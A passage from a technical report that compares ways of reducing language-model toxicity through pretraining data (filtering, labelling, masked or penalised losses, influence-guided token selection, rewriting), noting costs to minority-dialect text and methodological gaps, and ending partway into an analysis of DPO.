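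Filtering at 0.2 produced the largest single drop in toxicity and did little harm to the model, raising the loss on the least toxic text by 0.03 and lowering LAMBADA accuracy by 1.6 points. Filtering at 0.05 did much more. By the team's comparison, it harmed the model about as much as cutting its size by two thirds, and the filtered model did worse than the smaller one on LAMBADA.

The loss on toxic text rose much more, by 0.90 under the strictest filter, which multiplies the perplexity by about 2.5. This is partly the purpose of filtering, since a model that assigns toxic text a low probability will seldom generate it. But the model also gets worse at predicting harmless text by and about minority groups, which Perspective sometimes misjudges as toxic.

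### The cost to text about and by minority groups

To measure this, Welbl and colleagues compared the filtered models' loss with the unfiltered model's on the same sentences. Some came from Wikipedia articles about actors and about Americans of various ethnic backgrounds. Others were tweets, 10,000 in African American English and 10,000 in what the dataset labels White-aligned English.

Filtering raised the loss for every group, but by different amounts, which created new gaps between groups as well as widening existing ones. The unfiltered model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but the filtered model did worse on text about female actors. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it.

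On the tweets, filtering widened an existing gap in loss between the two dialects. The unfiltered model had a loss of 5.53 on African American English and 4.77 on the other dialect, probably because so little of C4 is in African American English (0.07% of documents, by an earlier estimate). Perspective gives toxicity scores above 0.5 to 27.9% of the African American English tweets and 15.4% of the others, so a filter based on it removes a larger share of the dialect that was already scarce.

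The same bias appears when the tweets are used as prompts. The filtered model's automatically scored toxicity probability was 0.22 after African American English tweets and 0.14 after the others. Human raters found no such difference, giving average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, with margins of error about as large as the ratings.

Loss is a one-sided test of this kind of harm, and Welbl and colleagues prove why for filters that act on a model's output. Suppose a program writes a document x of n tokens and keeps it with probability c(x), starting again if it rejects the document. To prevent an endless loop, c(x) never falls below some small number ε. If the model gives the document probability p(x), the filtered system gives it

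p(x) · c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate. Since Z is at most 1 and c(x) is at least ε, the new probability is at least ε · p(x). Taking logarithms and dividing by n shows that the loss per token can rise by at most

(1/n) · ln(1/ε)

If ε is one in a hundred million and a document has 500 tokens, this is 18.4/500, or about 0.04. A classifier that rejected almost every text about actresses would therefore barely change the loss, even though the system would almost never write one. So a small gap in loss doesn't rule out harm to a group, though a large gap is evidence of it.

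Some other detoxification methods also have this problem. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found it in a family of techniques that includes PPLM and GeDi. They compared text quality across dialects and identity terms, using automatic measures and human ratings. According to VentureBeat's *study finds that detoxified language models might marginalize minority voices* (2021), three kinds of detoxification raised GPT-2's perplexity disproportionately on African American English and on text that mentions minority identities.

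Xu and colleagues trace the failures to spurious correlations in the datasets the methods rely on. If a word like "gay" appears mostly in abusive comments, a classifier can learn to treat the word as abuse. A developer who leaves the pretraining data unfiltered and steers with such a classifier therefore still has this problem, but it occurs when the model is used.

### Five thresholds and a reversed filter

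DeepMind applied strict filters to a corpus already cleaned with a word list. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* tests milder filters on less processed text. Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters to study choices about data, including its age, sources and quality. For toxicity, they removed documents with Perspective scores above a threshold of 0.95, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 or 0.3, both from C4 without its word filter and from the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that includes books, code and research papers. They trained another model with the word filter instead, and one on C4 with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents (those scoring below 0.06).

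They then measured toxic generation with RealToxicityPrompts and a set of prompts about gender, race and religion. To measure toxicity detection, they trained each model further on labelled examples from three datasets and scored it by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one. To measure general ability, they trained each model to answer questions and tested it on a range of question-answering datasets.

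In the table, the figures for toxic and non-toxic prompts are toxicity probabilities, in per cent. The identity column gives the average share of toxic continuations, also in per cent. The last two columns show the average change relative to unfiltered C4.

| Filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | Identity prompts | Detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
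| Inverse, below 0.06 removed | 92% | 87.8 | 49.6 | 4.8 | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 84.6 | 41.8 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 removed | 98% | 84.3 | 41.9 | 3.9 | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 removed | 95% | 81.1 | 40.3 | 3.1 | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 removed | 86% | 71.3 | 34.8 | 2.4 | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 removed | 76% | 65.2 | 30.0 | 1.8 | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 removed | 61% | 55.0 | 19.8 | 1.2 | −5.2% | −2.7% |
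| Word list | 79% | 74.7 | 31.8 | 2.3 | −1.8% | not given |

Both teams found that removing about 40% of C4 roughly halved the toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, from 44% to 20% at DeepMind and from 41.8% to 19.8% here. The classifier also filtered better than the word list. At the 0.5 threshold, it removed slightly more text and lowered all three toxicity figures further.

Filtering the Pile had weaker effects. The 0.3 threshold left 60% of the data and lowered the toxicity probability from 88.9% to 78.5% on toxic prompts and from 44.4% to 31.4% on other prompts.

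### Writing toxic text and recognising it

Longpre and colleagues describe a trade-off in which models trained on less toxic text generate less of it but are also worse at recognising it. This would make sense if both abilities draw on the same knowledge of how insults and slurs work. The loss of recognition matters because online platforms use language models for moderation, and some steering methods rely on the model's own ability to identify toxic text.

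At the 0.5 threshold, however, filtering reduced toxicity on non-toxic prompts by 28% and detection by only 1.8%. Detection fell noticeably only at the 0.3 threshold, and mostly on DynaHate, a dataset of adversarial hate speech examples. The score on DynaHate's fourth round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the score on ToxiGen fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The further training on labelled examples probably taught the filtered models much of what they had missed, so a test without that training might show a bigger gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

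The inverse filter gave the best detection of any toxicity filter on every dataset, and Longpre and colleagues recommend it for training moderation models. But its advantage is small compared with the noise in individual scores. They report results for unfiltered C4 from two sets of experiments, and the two scores on one dataset differ by 1.9 points despite identical training data. The averages over all the detection tests differ by only about 0.1 points, and the inverse filter's average is 1.2 points higher, so the difference is probably real. Still, results from a single model are weak evidence for a recommendation.

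Removing the cleanest 8% of the data raises the share of text with a toxicity score above 0.5 only from about 24% to 26%. Yet the model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts rose by nearly 8 points, and its question answering improved. Such a small increase in toxic text makes it less clear that the extra toxicity caused these changes.

A possible explanation is that the inverse filter acted partly as a quality filter. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents tend to have higher text quality than those with low toxicity. Books, for example, had the most profanity and sexual content of any source in the Pile and were also among the best written. The pages with the lowest toxicity scores may include a lot of dull filler, and a model may learn more without them.

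### Why better text made models more toxic

The experiments with quality filters fit this explanation. Longpre and colleagues used a classifier that gives higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and selected websites. Removing the lowest-quality 27% of C4 improved question answering and detection by 1.2% each, but it also raised their combined measure of toxic generation by 11.1%. That measure rose by at least 7.3% at all four quality thresholds.

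The combined measure exaggerates the effect. It averages the relative changes on the three kinds of prompt, so the identity prompts dominate because their rates are so low. The baseline for identity prompts was 3.4% in these experiments and 3.9% in the toxicity experiments, although the training data was the same. With the second baseline, the 11.1% falls to about 6%. On non-toxic prompts, the toxicity probability rose from 41.8% to between 44% and 46%, a modest but consistent increase.

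More surprisingly, removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic generation, by 9.7%. Longpre and colleagues have no explanation for this and take it as a sign that a single score can't capture quality. The unfiltered model may also have happened to be slightly less toxic than a typical run, which would make every filter look worse by comparison. Checking this would require repeating the training runs.

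Their experiments with the Pile also support the link between books and toxicity. They retrained the model several times, leaving out one type of source each time. Leaving out books, 7% of the data, lowered toxic generation by 6.2% and toxicity detection by 1.3%. Leaving out pages that Reddit users had linked to had nearly the same effect. Leaving out Wikipedia, only 2% of the data, raised toxic generation by 4.2%. Developers who choose sources only for their quality therefore also change how toxic the model will be.

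### Less toxic text, or simply less text

Every toxicity filter also makes the corpus smaller, which could explain some of the lost ability. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for question answering. They trained every model for the same number of steps, enough for about 185 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained for as long as the others but on less varied text.

Comparing filters that kept similar amounts of C4 helps a little:

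| Removed from C4 | Data kept | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-quality text | 73% | +1.2% |
| Most toxic text | 76% | −2.0% |
| Highest-quality text | 73% | −3.1% |

The three corpora are about equally large, so size alone doesn't decide the outcome. But none of them was made by discarding pages at random, which would be the neutral comparison. Discarding the worst pages helps a model and discarding the best ones hurts it, so the effect of random removal is probably somewhere in between. If random removal lowered performance by 1%, shrinkage would account for half of the toxicity filter's penalty, and at 2% it would account for all of it.

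The fall in toxic generation is harder to attribute to the smaller corpus, because the quality filters removed up to 54% of C4 and toxicity rose. The fall must therefore depend on which text the toxicity filter removes. Removing toxic content may not be the only cause, since the same filter also removes books, erotica, angry political writing and dialect, which changes the mixture of topics and styles.

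The missing control is a model trained after removing an equal amount of harmless text from the corpus. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained one at a much smaller scale in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. Their models learn from 100 million words, about what a 13-year-old has heard, and one training run takes around 30 GPU hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT, an older standard model. The corpus consists largely of speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Even so, two classifiers marked 3.39% of its sentences as toxic or hateful, and when the team read 200 of these, they agreed with the label for the vast majority.

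Trhlik and colleagues trained one model on the full corpus, one without the toxic sentences, and one without an equal number of non-toxic sentences. Both removals slightly lowered scores on tests of grammar and basic knowledge, by about the same amount. Removing the toxic sentences clearly reduced social bias, much more than removing the non-toxic ones did. They trained a fourth model on a corpus in which a large language model had rewritten the toxic sentences politely. It performed slightly better than the full-corpus model, but its bias fell surprisingly little. The researchers suspect that the rewriting introduced the larger model's biases.

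The equal drop suggests that a model loses a little ability when its corpus shrinks, and that toxic sentences contribute no more to that ability than other sentences do. This may not carry over directly to C4, where the 0.3 threshold removes 39% of the text instead of 3%, and removes whole documents instead of single sentences.

The finding about bias is less informative about toxicity in this report's sense, because Trhlik and colleagues did not measure toxic generation. Their models, like BERT, fill in hidden words and don't write continuations. The bias tests use pairs of sentences, one with a stereotype and one without, and count how often the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability. It can do so even when the language is polite. The team used several random seeds only in a separate experiment on gender balance, so we don't know how much the toxicity-removal results would vary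 from one seed to another.

### The advice to keep toxic text

Longpre and colleagues conclude from the trade-off that developers should use pretraining to build a model's ability to recognise toxicity, and worry less about what the model writes at that stage. They reason that developers can now reduce toxic generation afterwards, through instruction training or steering.

The experiments don't test this advice. The team measured toxic generation in uncorrected base models, and detection in copies trained further only for that task. To support the advice, they would need to correct the filtered and unfiltered models in the same way and show that the unfiltered ones ended up at least as civil, or equally civil with less damage. They cite the DeepMind paper as an example of steering, but in that paper the filtered model was still less toxic after steering with every method tested.

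The trade-off applies only if one model has to do both jobs. A developer could instead train a detector on unfiltered text and use it to select the output of a filtered model, much as DExperts keeps its knowledge of toxic comments in a separate anti-expert. The advice makes more sense for activation steering, but PPLM was the only such method in these experiments, and it was too weak on toxic prompts to show a difference. Later experiments supply the missing step, including some at larger scale that follow filtering with safety training.

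## Labelling, rewriting or penalising toxic text during training

Besides deleting toxic text or training on it unchanged, developers can put a label in front of it, leave toxic words out of the loss, penalise the model for predicting them, or have another model rewrite the text politely before training begins. Developers hope the model will then be able to recognise toxic text without having learned to write it, but only some of the experiments test for recognition.

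### Labels in the training text

Prabhumoye and colleagues developed two ways of labelling the samples in the Nvidia corpus by their Perspective scores. MEDA puts a number in front of a sample, either "toxicity: 0.1" or "toxicity: 0.5". INST puts an instruction or description there, such as "This is a non-toxic post." Both follow the same algorithm:

1. If a sample scores 0.5 or more, the program adds the toxic label with a probability of 90%.
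2. If it scores below 0.1, the program adds the non-toxic label, with a probability of 50% for MEDA and 90% for INST.
3. All other samples stay as they are.

The program skips some samples at random so that the model also learns from toxic text without a label. Under INST, 3.7% of all samples had the toxic label, 31.1% had the non-toxic one and 65.1% had none.

The team trained models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, training each size on 96 million samples and, separately, on 150 million. They later added a few models with 8.3 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained models on filtered data, in which they had replaced every sample that scored 0.5 or more with a civil one. This filtered corpus was as large as the original, unlike those in most earlier experiments.

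The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 continuations, on all the RealToxicityPrompts prompts, for models trained on 150 million samples.

| Training data | Label before the prompt | 1.3 billion parameters | 8.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | none | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Filtered at 0.5 | none | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| MEDA | none | 0.34 | not trained |
| INST | none | 0.34 | 0.30 |
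| MEDA | non-toxic | 0.16 | not trained |
| INST | non-toxic | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Averaged over the four smaller set-ups, INST with the non-toxic label cut the toxicity probability by 61%, MEDA by 54% and filtering by 17%. Without a label before the prompt, INST cut it by only about 8% and MEDA by 11%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the label at generation time. Labelling during training prepares a model to be steered by prompt, and filtering works better if the label is left out of the prompt.

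The team did not run a control with "This is a non-toxic post." in front of the prompts for the ordinary model or the filtered one. A civil opening may make a civil continuation more likely in any model, so some of the 61% may not be due to the labelled training data.

The filter was also mild. When the team lowered the filter's threshold to 0.35 for the smallest set-up, the toxicity probability fell by 37%, compared with 59% for INST with its label. The filtered model needs no label, and nobody can use one to reverse the effect. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their models would write toxic text if given the toxic label.

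Labels still did far more here than attribute tokens did for GPT-2, probably because toxic labels were much more common. About 5.6 million samples had a toxic label in the longer INST runs, compared with perhaps 3,000 documents in the GPT-2 experiment. Larger models also seem to need fewer labels. With 96 million samples, putting the non-toxic label on only 3.8% of samples instead of 31% shrank the reduction in toxicity from 59% to 37% in the 357-million-parameter model, but only from 63% to 60% in the 1.3-billion-parameter one.

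### Whether labelled models recognise toxicity

Filtering improved detection more than labelling did, although Prabhumoye and colleagues had expected filtering to damage detection and labelling to protect it. They showed each model 32 classified examples and asked it to classify new ones, for instance as offensive or not. The area under the ROC curve improved by an average of 1.3% with INST and 1.4% with MEDA, and by 2.5% with filtering.

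These differences mean little, because the smaller models could barely do the task. Their average scores ranged from about 48 to 57, where 50 is chance. The 8.3-billion-parameter models did better, scoring 54.7 for the ordinary model, 61.7 for INST and 61.0 for filtering. At most, then, INST improved detection over the ordinary model, and the filtered model, which had read almost no highly toxic samples, improved nearly as much. In a separate test, the team removed toxic documents without replacing them, and detection fell by 8%. The size of the corpus may therefore matter more than its toxic part, though a single run with scores this close to chance can't establish that.

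A model trained on INST's labelled text could also detect toxicity using the same Bayes' rule calculation as GeDi, though the team did not try this. For example, if 4% of texts are toxic and the model assigns a comment 100 times as much probability after the toxic label as after the non-toxic one, the odds that the comment is toxic are 100 × 4/96, or about 4 to 1. The team's detection tests left out the labels, so they may have missed some of what the model learned from the labels.

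### Labelling from the start or only at the end

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared five training objectives that use a score for how well text meets human preferences. The best was conditional training, in which the model learns to predict text given its score. If c is the label that the score determines, the loss on a text is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(x_t | c, x₁ … x_{t−1})

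Conditional training uses the ordinary loss but puts a label in front of the text, so it is similar to INST and MEDA. At generation time, the developer supplies the label for good text. According to Korbak and colleagues, the method reduced undesirable content by up to a factor of ten, both without a prompt and with prompts chosen to provoke it. It did not lower performance on other tasks, but those tasks did not test whether the models recognise toxicity.

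*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* also tested when to introduce labels. One model was trained with labels throughout a run of 3.3 billion tokens, while others had ordinary pretraining first and were trained with labels only for the last 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. The model with labels throughout ended up much less toxic than either. A later version of the work, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), adds a test with adversarial prompts. In that test, labels throughout were always better than labels in the last 330 million tokens, but only tended to be better than labels in the last 1.6 billion.

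Korbak and colleagues take this to mean that developers should not let a model learn undesirable behaviour and then unlearn it. But the model with labels throughout also had about twice as much labelled text as the second model and ten times as much as the third. The gap was narrower for the model with 1.6 billion labelled tokens, which suggests that the amount matters too. A fairer test would give two models the same number of labelled tokens, one early in training and the other late.

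The runs were also short, at about 1% of the length of the longer INST runs. All of these models were trained on data that included toxic text, so the comparison covers ways of treating such text but does not show whether removing it would have been better still.

### Leaving toxic text out of the loss

Labels still teach a model to write toxic text, if only under one label. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tried to avoid this by changing the loss. Their method, SLUNG, keeps toxic sentences in the text that the model reads but does not reward the model for predicting them. A classifier first marks each token as high-risk or low-risk according to the sentence it belongs to. With p for the probability that the model gives to the token that comes next, the loss for each kind of token is:

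| Token | Loss |
|---|---|
| Low-risk | −log p |
| High-risk, masked version | 0 |
| High-risk, unlikelihood version | −log(1 − p) |

The masked version ignores the model's prediction of a toxic token. The unlikelihood version penalises a high probability for it.

The model can still learn from the text that follows a toxic passage. Suppose an insult appears in a forum thread and the next comment is "Please keep this civil." To predict that reply, the model has to use the insult, so training on the reply also changes how the model processes the insult.

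Wang and colleagues tested this on OLMo 1B, an open model whose makers had filtered its training data for toxicity. They took a copy from just before the end of pretraining and reran training on the last 4 billion tokens, replacing some documents with Reddit documents that had failed the filter. The Reddit documents made up about 5% of the text, or 212 million tokens. Of those, 34 million tokens, less than 1% of the text, were in clearly toxic sentences, which the classifier scored above 0.99.

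They compared the two versions of SLUNG with the original OLMo and two other models. They trained one of these on all the added text with the ordinary loss and the other on only the non-toxic sentences in that text. They ran each method three times, using different documents each time. To test recognition of toxic text, they trained probes on the models' last-layer activations to separate toxic comments from harmless ones.

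The original OLMo wrote the least toxic text and had the worst probe results. Training on all the Reddit text with the ordinary loss made the model clearly more toxic. Adding only the non-toxic sentences did not improve recognition, so the other models' gains must have come from the toxic sentences rather than from Reddit's style or topics. Both SLUNG versions recognised toxic text better than the model trained with the ordinary loss, and wrote less of it. The ranking held after further training on 150,000 instruction examples, which also improved recognition in all the models.

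Masking did not visibly worsen the model's predictions of non-toxic text. Perplexity on held-out ordinary text was the same for all methods, to within 0.01. On harmless Reddit text, it was 17.14 for the masked version, 17.41 for the ordinary loss and 17.91 for the unlikelihood version. The unlikelihood penalty seems to have made the model also avoid some harmless Reddit language. The team had applied the penalty only to clearly toxic sentences, because penalising the doubtful ones made the model slightly worse.

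This is the best evidence so far that a model can benefit from training on toxic text without learning to generate much of it. It also bears on the argument for keeping toxic text in pretraining, because better probe results suggest a clearer representation of toxicity, which activation steering is supposed to need. A SLUNG model might therefore be both less toxic before steering and easy to steer, but Wang and colleagues did not steer their models, so this is untested. Their toxicity test also generated only one continuation for each of 2,000 prompts, always choosing the most likely token, which can miss toxic continuations that random sampling would find.

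### Finding the tokens that promote toxicity

SLUNG uses a classifier to choose its tokens. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for the training tokens that contribute most to toxic output, whether or not they look toxic themselves. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more. Retraining the model for each example would measure this directly but take far too long.

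Let f be the log-probability of a certain toxic continuation, and L the loss on a training example. The influence of the example on the continuation is

I = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L

The gradients ∇f and ∇L describe how f and L change with each weight. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and its inverse adjusts for how strongly the rest of the data constrains each weight. In a toy model with two weights, let H be the identity matrix and ∇f = (2, 0). A training example with ∇L = (−1, 3) has an influence of 2, so giving it more weight makes the toxic continuation more likely. An example with ∇L = (0, −4) has no influence, because learning from it changes only the second weight.

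Coalson and colleagues first took the usual approach of averaging influence over many toxic continuations and removing the most influential training documents. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by only 10% at most. Removing half lowered it by a third but raised perplexity by 21%.

One problem was that common words such as "the" make any continuation likelier, toxic or not. The team therefore subtracted the influence on non-toxic continuations. Another was that most toxic documents are largely harmless, so they scored single tokens:

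S = −(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L_token

Here g_toxic and g_safe are the average gradients for toxic and non-toxic continuations. The paper omits the minus sign in this formula, apparently by mistake. The program selects tokens whose scores are in the top 1%, starting with the documents that have the most such tokens and the highest scores. It also selects one neighbouring token on each side, and stops once it has selected 2% of the training data.

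The model then trains with a modified loss, in which T is the set of selected tokens:

L = −Σ_{t∉T} log p(x_t | …) + λ Σ_{t∈T} log p(x_t | …)

The first sum is the ordinary loss on the remaining tokens. The second, weighted by λ, rewards the model for making the selected tokens less likely. With λ = 0, the objective ignores those tokens, as in masked SLUNG.

Scoring a billion tokens with a billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one H100 processor. A 160-million-parameter model could do it in 7.5 hours, and its selections worked about as well for the larger models. Even so, the team considers the method impractical for now at the scale of commercial models.

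### Results against filtering and preference training

Coalson and colleagues trained four models from scratch on a billion tokens of OpenWebText, repeated four times. One comparison was a filter that replaced documents with toxic scores above 0.25. Another was DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a finished model on pairs of continuations to prefer the better one. The third was RAD, a decoding method in which a second model scores the most likely next tokens and favours the civil ones. The table shows the results for Pythia-1B, with toxicity probabilities over 25 continuations. Detoxify scored the toxicity, so the figures are not comparable with Perspective scores.

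| Method | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.591 | 0.848 | 18.74 | 50.9% |
| Toxicity filter | 0.357 | 0.513 | 18.58 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 0.433 | 0.692 | 19.14 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 0.138 | 0.254 | not given | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 0.065 | 0.101 | 22.22 | 46.4% |
| IF-Guide and DPO | 0.048 | 0.076 | 22.59 | 45.8% |
| IF-Guide and RAD | 0.020 | 0.037 | not given | 47.4% |

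IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than the filter or DPO did. DPO and RAD lowered toxicity further in the IF-Guide model, but by a smaller proportion than in the ordinary model. DPO cut the toxicity probability by 26%, compared with 27% in the ordinary model, and RAD cut it by 69%, compared with 77%. In the Llama model, however, adding DPO to IF-Guide raised the probability slightly, from 0.085 to 0.092.

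IF-Guide greatly reduces a model's general ability. Coalson and colleagues measured perplexity only on non-toxic text, so the increase does not come only from assigning lower probability to insults. Pythia-1B with IF-Guide had higher perplexity and lower accuracy than an ordinary Pythia with 410 million parameters, which scored 20.80 and 47.6%. They expect the loss to shrink with more training data but have not tested this.

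The form of the penalty may be part of the reason. IF-Guide's penalty, λ log p, lowers the logit of a token with probability p through a gradient of size λ(1 − p), which stays near λ even when the token has become very unlikely. The gradient from SLUNG's unlikelihood penalty has size p, so it shrinks as the token becomes less likely. At p = 0.01 and λ = 1, the two gradients are 0.99 and 0.01. IF-Guide's loss also has no lower bound, because log p keeps falling as p approaches 0. With λ above 1, training became unstable and the models repeated the same tokens endlessly.

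In the 410-million-parameter model, ignoring the selected tokens (λ = 0) lowered the toxicity probability from 0.575 to 0.26 without any rise in perplexity, compared with 0.334 for the filter. This was about two thirds of the reduction achieved by the full penalty, which lowered the probability to 0.085 but raised perplexity by about one point. A developer who cares about general ability might reasonably choose to ignore the tokens rather than penalise them.

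IF-Guide's lead also depends on the test. The team chose its tokens using Detoxify and the training part of RealToxicityPrompts, then evaluated the models with Detoxify on other prompts from the same set. A second classifier, designed for implicit toxicity, gave Pythia-1B a toxicity probability of 0.563 without treatment, 0.230 with IF-Guide and 0.278 with RAD. IF-Guide therefore reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.4 on this classifier, compared with 9 on Detoxify. On BOLD, a set of prompts from Wikipedia, Detoxify scored RAD much lower than IF-Guide (0.016 against 0.054) and DPO about the same as IF-Guide.

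IF-Guide also reduces toxicity when applied after ordinary pretraining, which weakens the case for starting early, although Coalson and colleagues present it as a way to stop a model from learning toxic behaviour at all. They fine-tuned pretrained models with the modified loss on up to 800 million more tokens. The toxicity probability fell by a factor of 3.9 to 8.3, compared with 6.8 to 10.4 when IF-Guide was used from the start, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. These results differ from what Korbak and colleagues found with labels. The amount of late training may explain some of the difference, since the shortest labelled phase was only 330 million tokens.

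### Whether the model has a toxic direction

IF-Guide examines its models' internals but does not test whether the models can detect toxicity. Its introduction claims that they "inherently lack such toxic directions", and two experiments bear on this claim.

The first analysis used the logit lens, a technique that converts the activations of an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. It covered 426 prompts for which the ordinary Pythia-1B predicted a toxic word. In the ordinary model and the DPO model, toxic words became likely from about the tenth layer on. In the IF-Guide model, their average probability did not exceed 0.004 in any layer.

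The logit lens result shows that no layer predicts a toxic next word, but the model may still represent toxicity. It could detect that a prompt is abusive and use that to choose a civil continuation, and the logit lens would give the same result.

The second experiment suggests something like this happens. The team subtracted the average final-layer activations for 5,000 non-toxic prompts from the average for 5,000 toxic prompts, then added multiples of the difference while the model wrote. In the ordinary model, moving from −5 to +5 times this direction steadily raised the toxicity probability from about 0.47 to 0.69. In the IF-Guide model, positive multiples had no effect, while negative multiples raised the toxicity probability to 1.0.

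Coalson and colleagues conclude that their model has learned a direction that suppresses toxicity. When the prompt is toxic, the model's activations make toxic words less likely, and subtracting the direction removes this protection. This finding contradicts the introduction if "toxic direction" means any direction that distinguishes toxic prompts from others. The introduction's claim is true only in the narrower sense that no direction they found makes the model more toxic when added.

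Even the second experiment needs a control, because subtracting any two averages produces some direction, and steering strongly enough along it can disrupt a model. Steering with a random vector of the same length would test whether the effect is specific to toxicity, and a probe like those in the SLUNG experiments would measure how well the model separates toxic text from harmless text.

If the result holds, applying inference-time intervention to the final layer of an IF-Guide model would make its output more toxic, because the method subtracts a direction that points from non-toxic to toxic text. The procedure normally edits attention heads in other layers, where the effect might differ, but a developer could not assume that standard steering is safe here. IF-Guide did help against attacks through the prompt. Searches for strings that would provoke specific toxic output succeeded in 22%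 of cases with IF-Guide, compared with 39% to 43% for the ordinary and DPO versions of Pythia-410M. Someone who can edit the activations may find it much easier to provoke such output.

### Rewriting toxic text

The last option removes toxic wording and keeps the rest, as Trhlik and colleagues did with a small corpus. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, describe a more elaborate procedure called HSPD:

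1. A language model with 3 billion parameters receives a toxic text and an instruction to rewrite it acceptably.
2. A smaller model, trained on toxic text, predicts each next token alongside it. The program lowers the scores of tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly over the main one, and does so more forcefully when the two models disagree more.
3. The program produces 18 versions at different levels of randomness. It picks the one with the best average of two scores, one for low toxicity and one for similarity in meaning to the original.

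Most of the reduction in toxicity came from using the toxic model. GPT2-XL had a toxicity probability of 0.54 before treatment. Training it on texts that the main model had rewritten by instruction alone lowered this only to 0.48, while adding the toxic model lowered it to 0.26. As with DExperts, a separate toxic model helped make another model less toxic.

Shao and colleagues recommend the method for cleaning pretraining data, but they tested it by fine-tuning already trained models on 640 rewritten texts, not by pretraining a model on cleaned data. The table compares the full procedure with UniDetox, which fine-tunes on synthetic text instead. The prompts come from ToxiGen and concern the same kinds of groups as the rewritten texts.

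| Model | Toxicity, untreated | Toxicity, UniDetox | Toxicity, HSPD | Output perplexity, untreated | Output perplexity, HSPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.16 | 7.5 | 18.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 22.9 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 10.7 | 25.0 |

The drop from 0.42 to 0.18 reported in the abstract for GPT2-XL is measured against the best rival methods. The drop from the untreated model is larger. The output also became less fluent and more repetitive. For GPT2-XL, the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.43 to 0.22. Detoxify helped to choose the rewritten texts and also graded the models, so its errors affect both selection and evaluation.

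More seriously, the examples show that rewriting can preserve a hateful claim or reverse a text's meaning. One original text uses a slur to claim that Jews are in charge, and the rewritten version is "the Jews have taken control". This removes the slur but keeps the hateful claim in a form that a classifier is less likely to flag, which could teach a model to express hate politely. Another rewrite turns an insult against foreigners into a statement that they "just don't bother me", which could teach the model something the original text didn't say.

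Shao and colleagues did not test whether their models recognise toxicity, but much of that ability probably survives because they fine-tuned models already pretrained on ordinary web text. But a model pretrained only on rewritten text may learn little about recognising toxicity from polite paraphrases, since harmless sentences from toxic Reddit documents did not improve recognition in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

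Compute is another obstacle. Toxic samples make up about 4% of the Nvidia corpus, or 14 billion tokens. Producing 18 versions of each would mean generating about 250 billion tokens, nearly as many as the longer INST training runs used.

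## What preference training changes inside a toxic model

Developers who leave toxic text in the pretraining data can still correct the model afterwards with preference training. Research on direct preference optimisation (DPO) suggests that this training does not erase what the model learned from toxic text, so the toxic share of the data may still matter. This finding led other researchers to propose adding toxic text on purpose.

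### The DPO loss

DPO uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt x: a preferred one, y⁺, and a rejected one, y⁻. Let π be the probabilities from the model in training and π₀ those from a frozen copy of the original model. The loss on one pair is

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. At the start of training the two copies are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the civil continuation and halves that of the toxic one. The bracket becomes log 4, and with β = 1 the loss falls to −log 0.8, or 0.22.

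The preference-training loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the toxic and non-toxic continuations, so a model can reach a low loss while retaining the ability to write the toxic one.

### Vectors that promote toxic words

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO does inside GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. Besides its attention heads, each layer has a feed-forward block of 4,096 neurons. Every neuron has a key vector k, which determines when it fires, and a value vector v, which is what it adds to the model's activations x. The block's output is

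Σ m_i v_i, with m_i = f(k_i · x)

where f leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into zero or a small negative number. A value vector makes some words more likely and others less. If e is the output vector of a word, adding m·v multiplies the word's probability by exp(m e·v), before rescaling. With m = 2 and e·v = 0.5, the word becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to a word that v does not affect.

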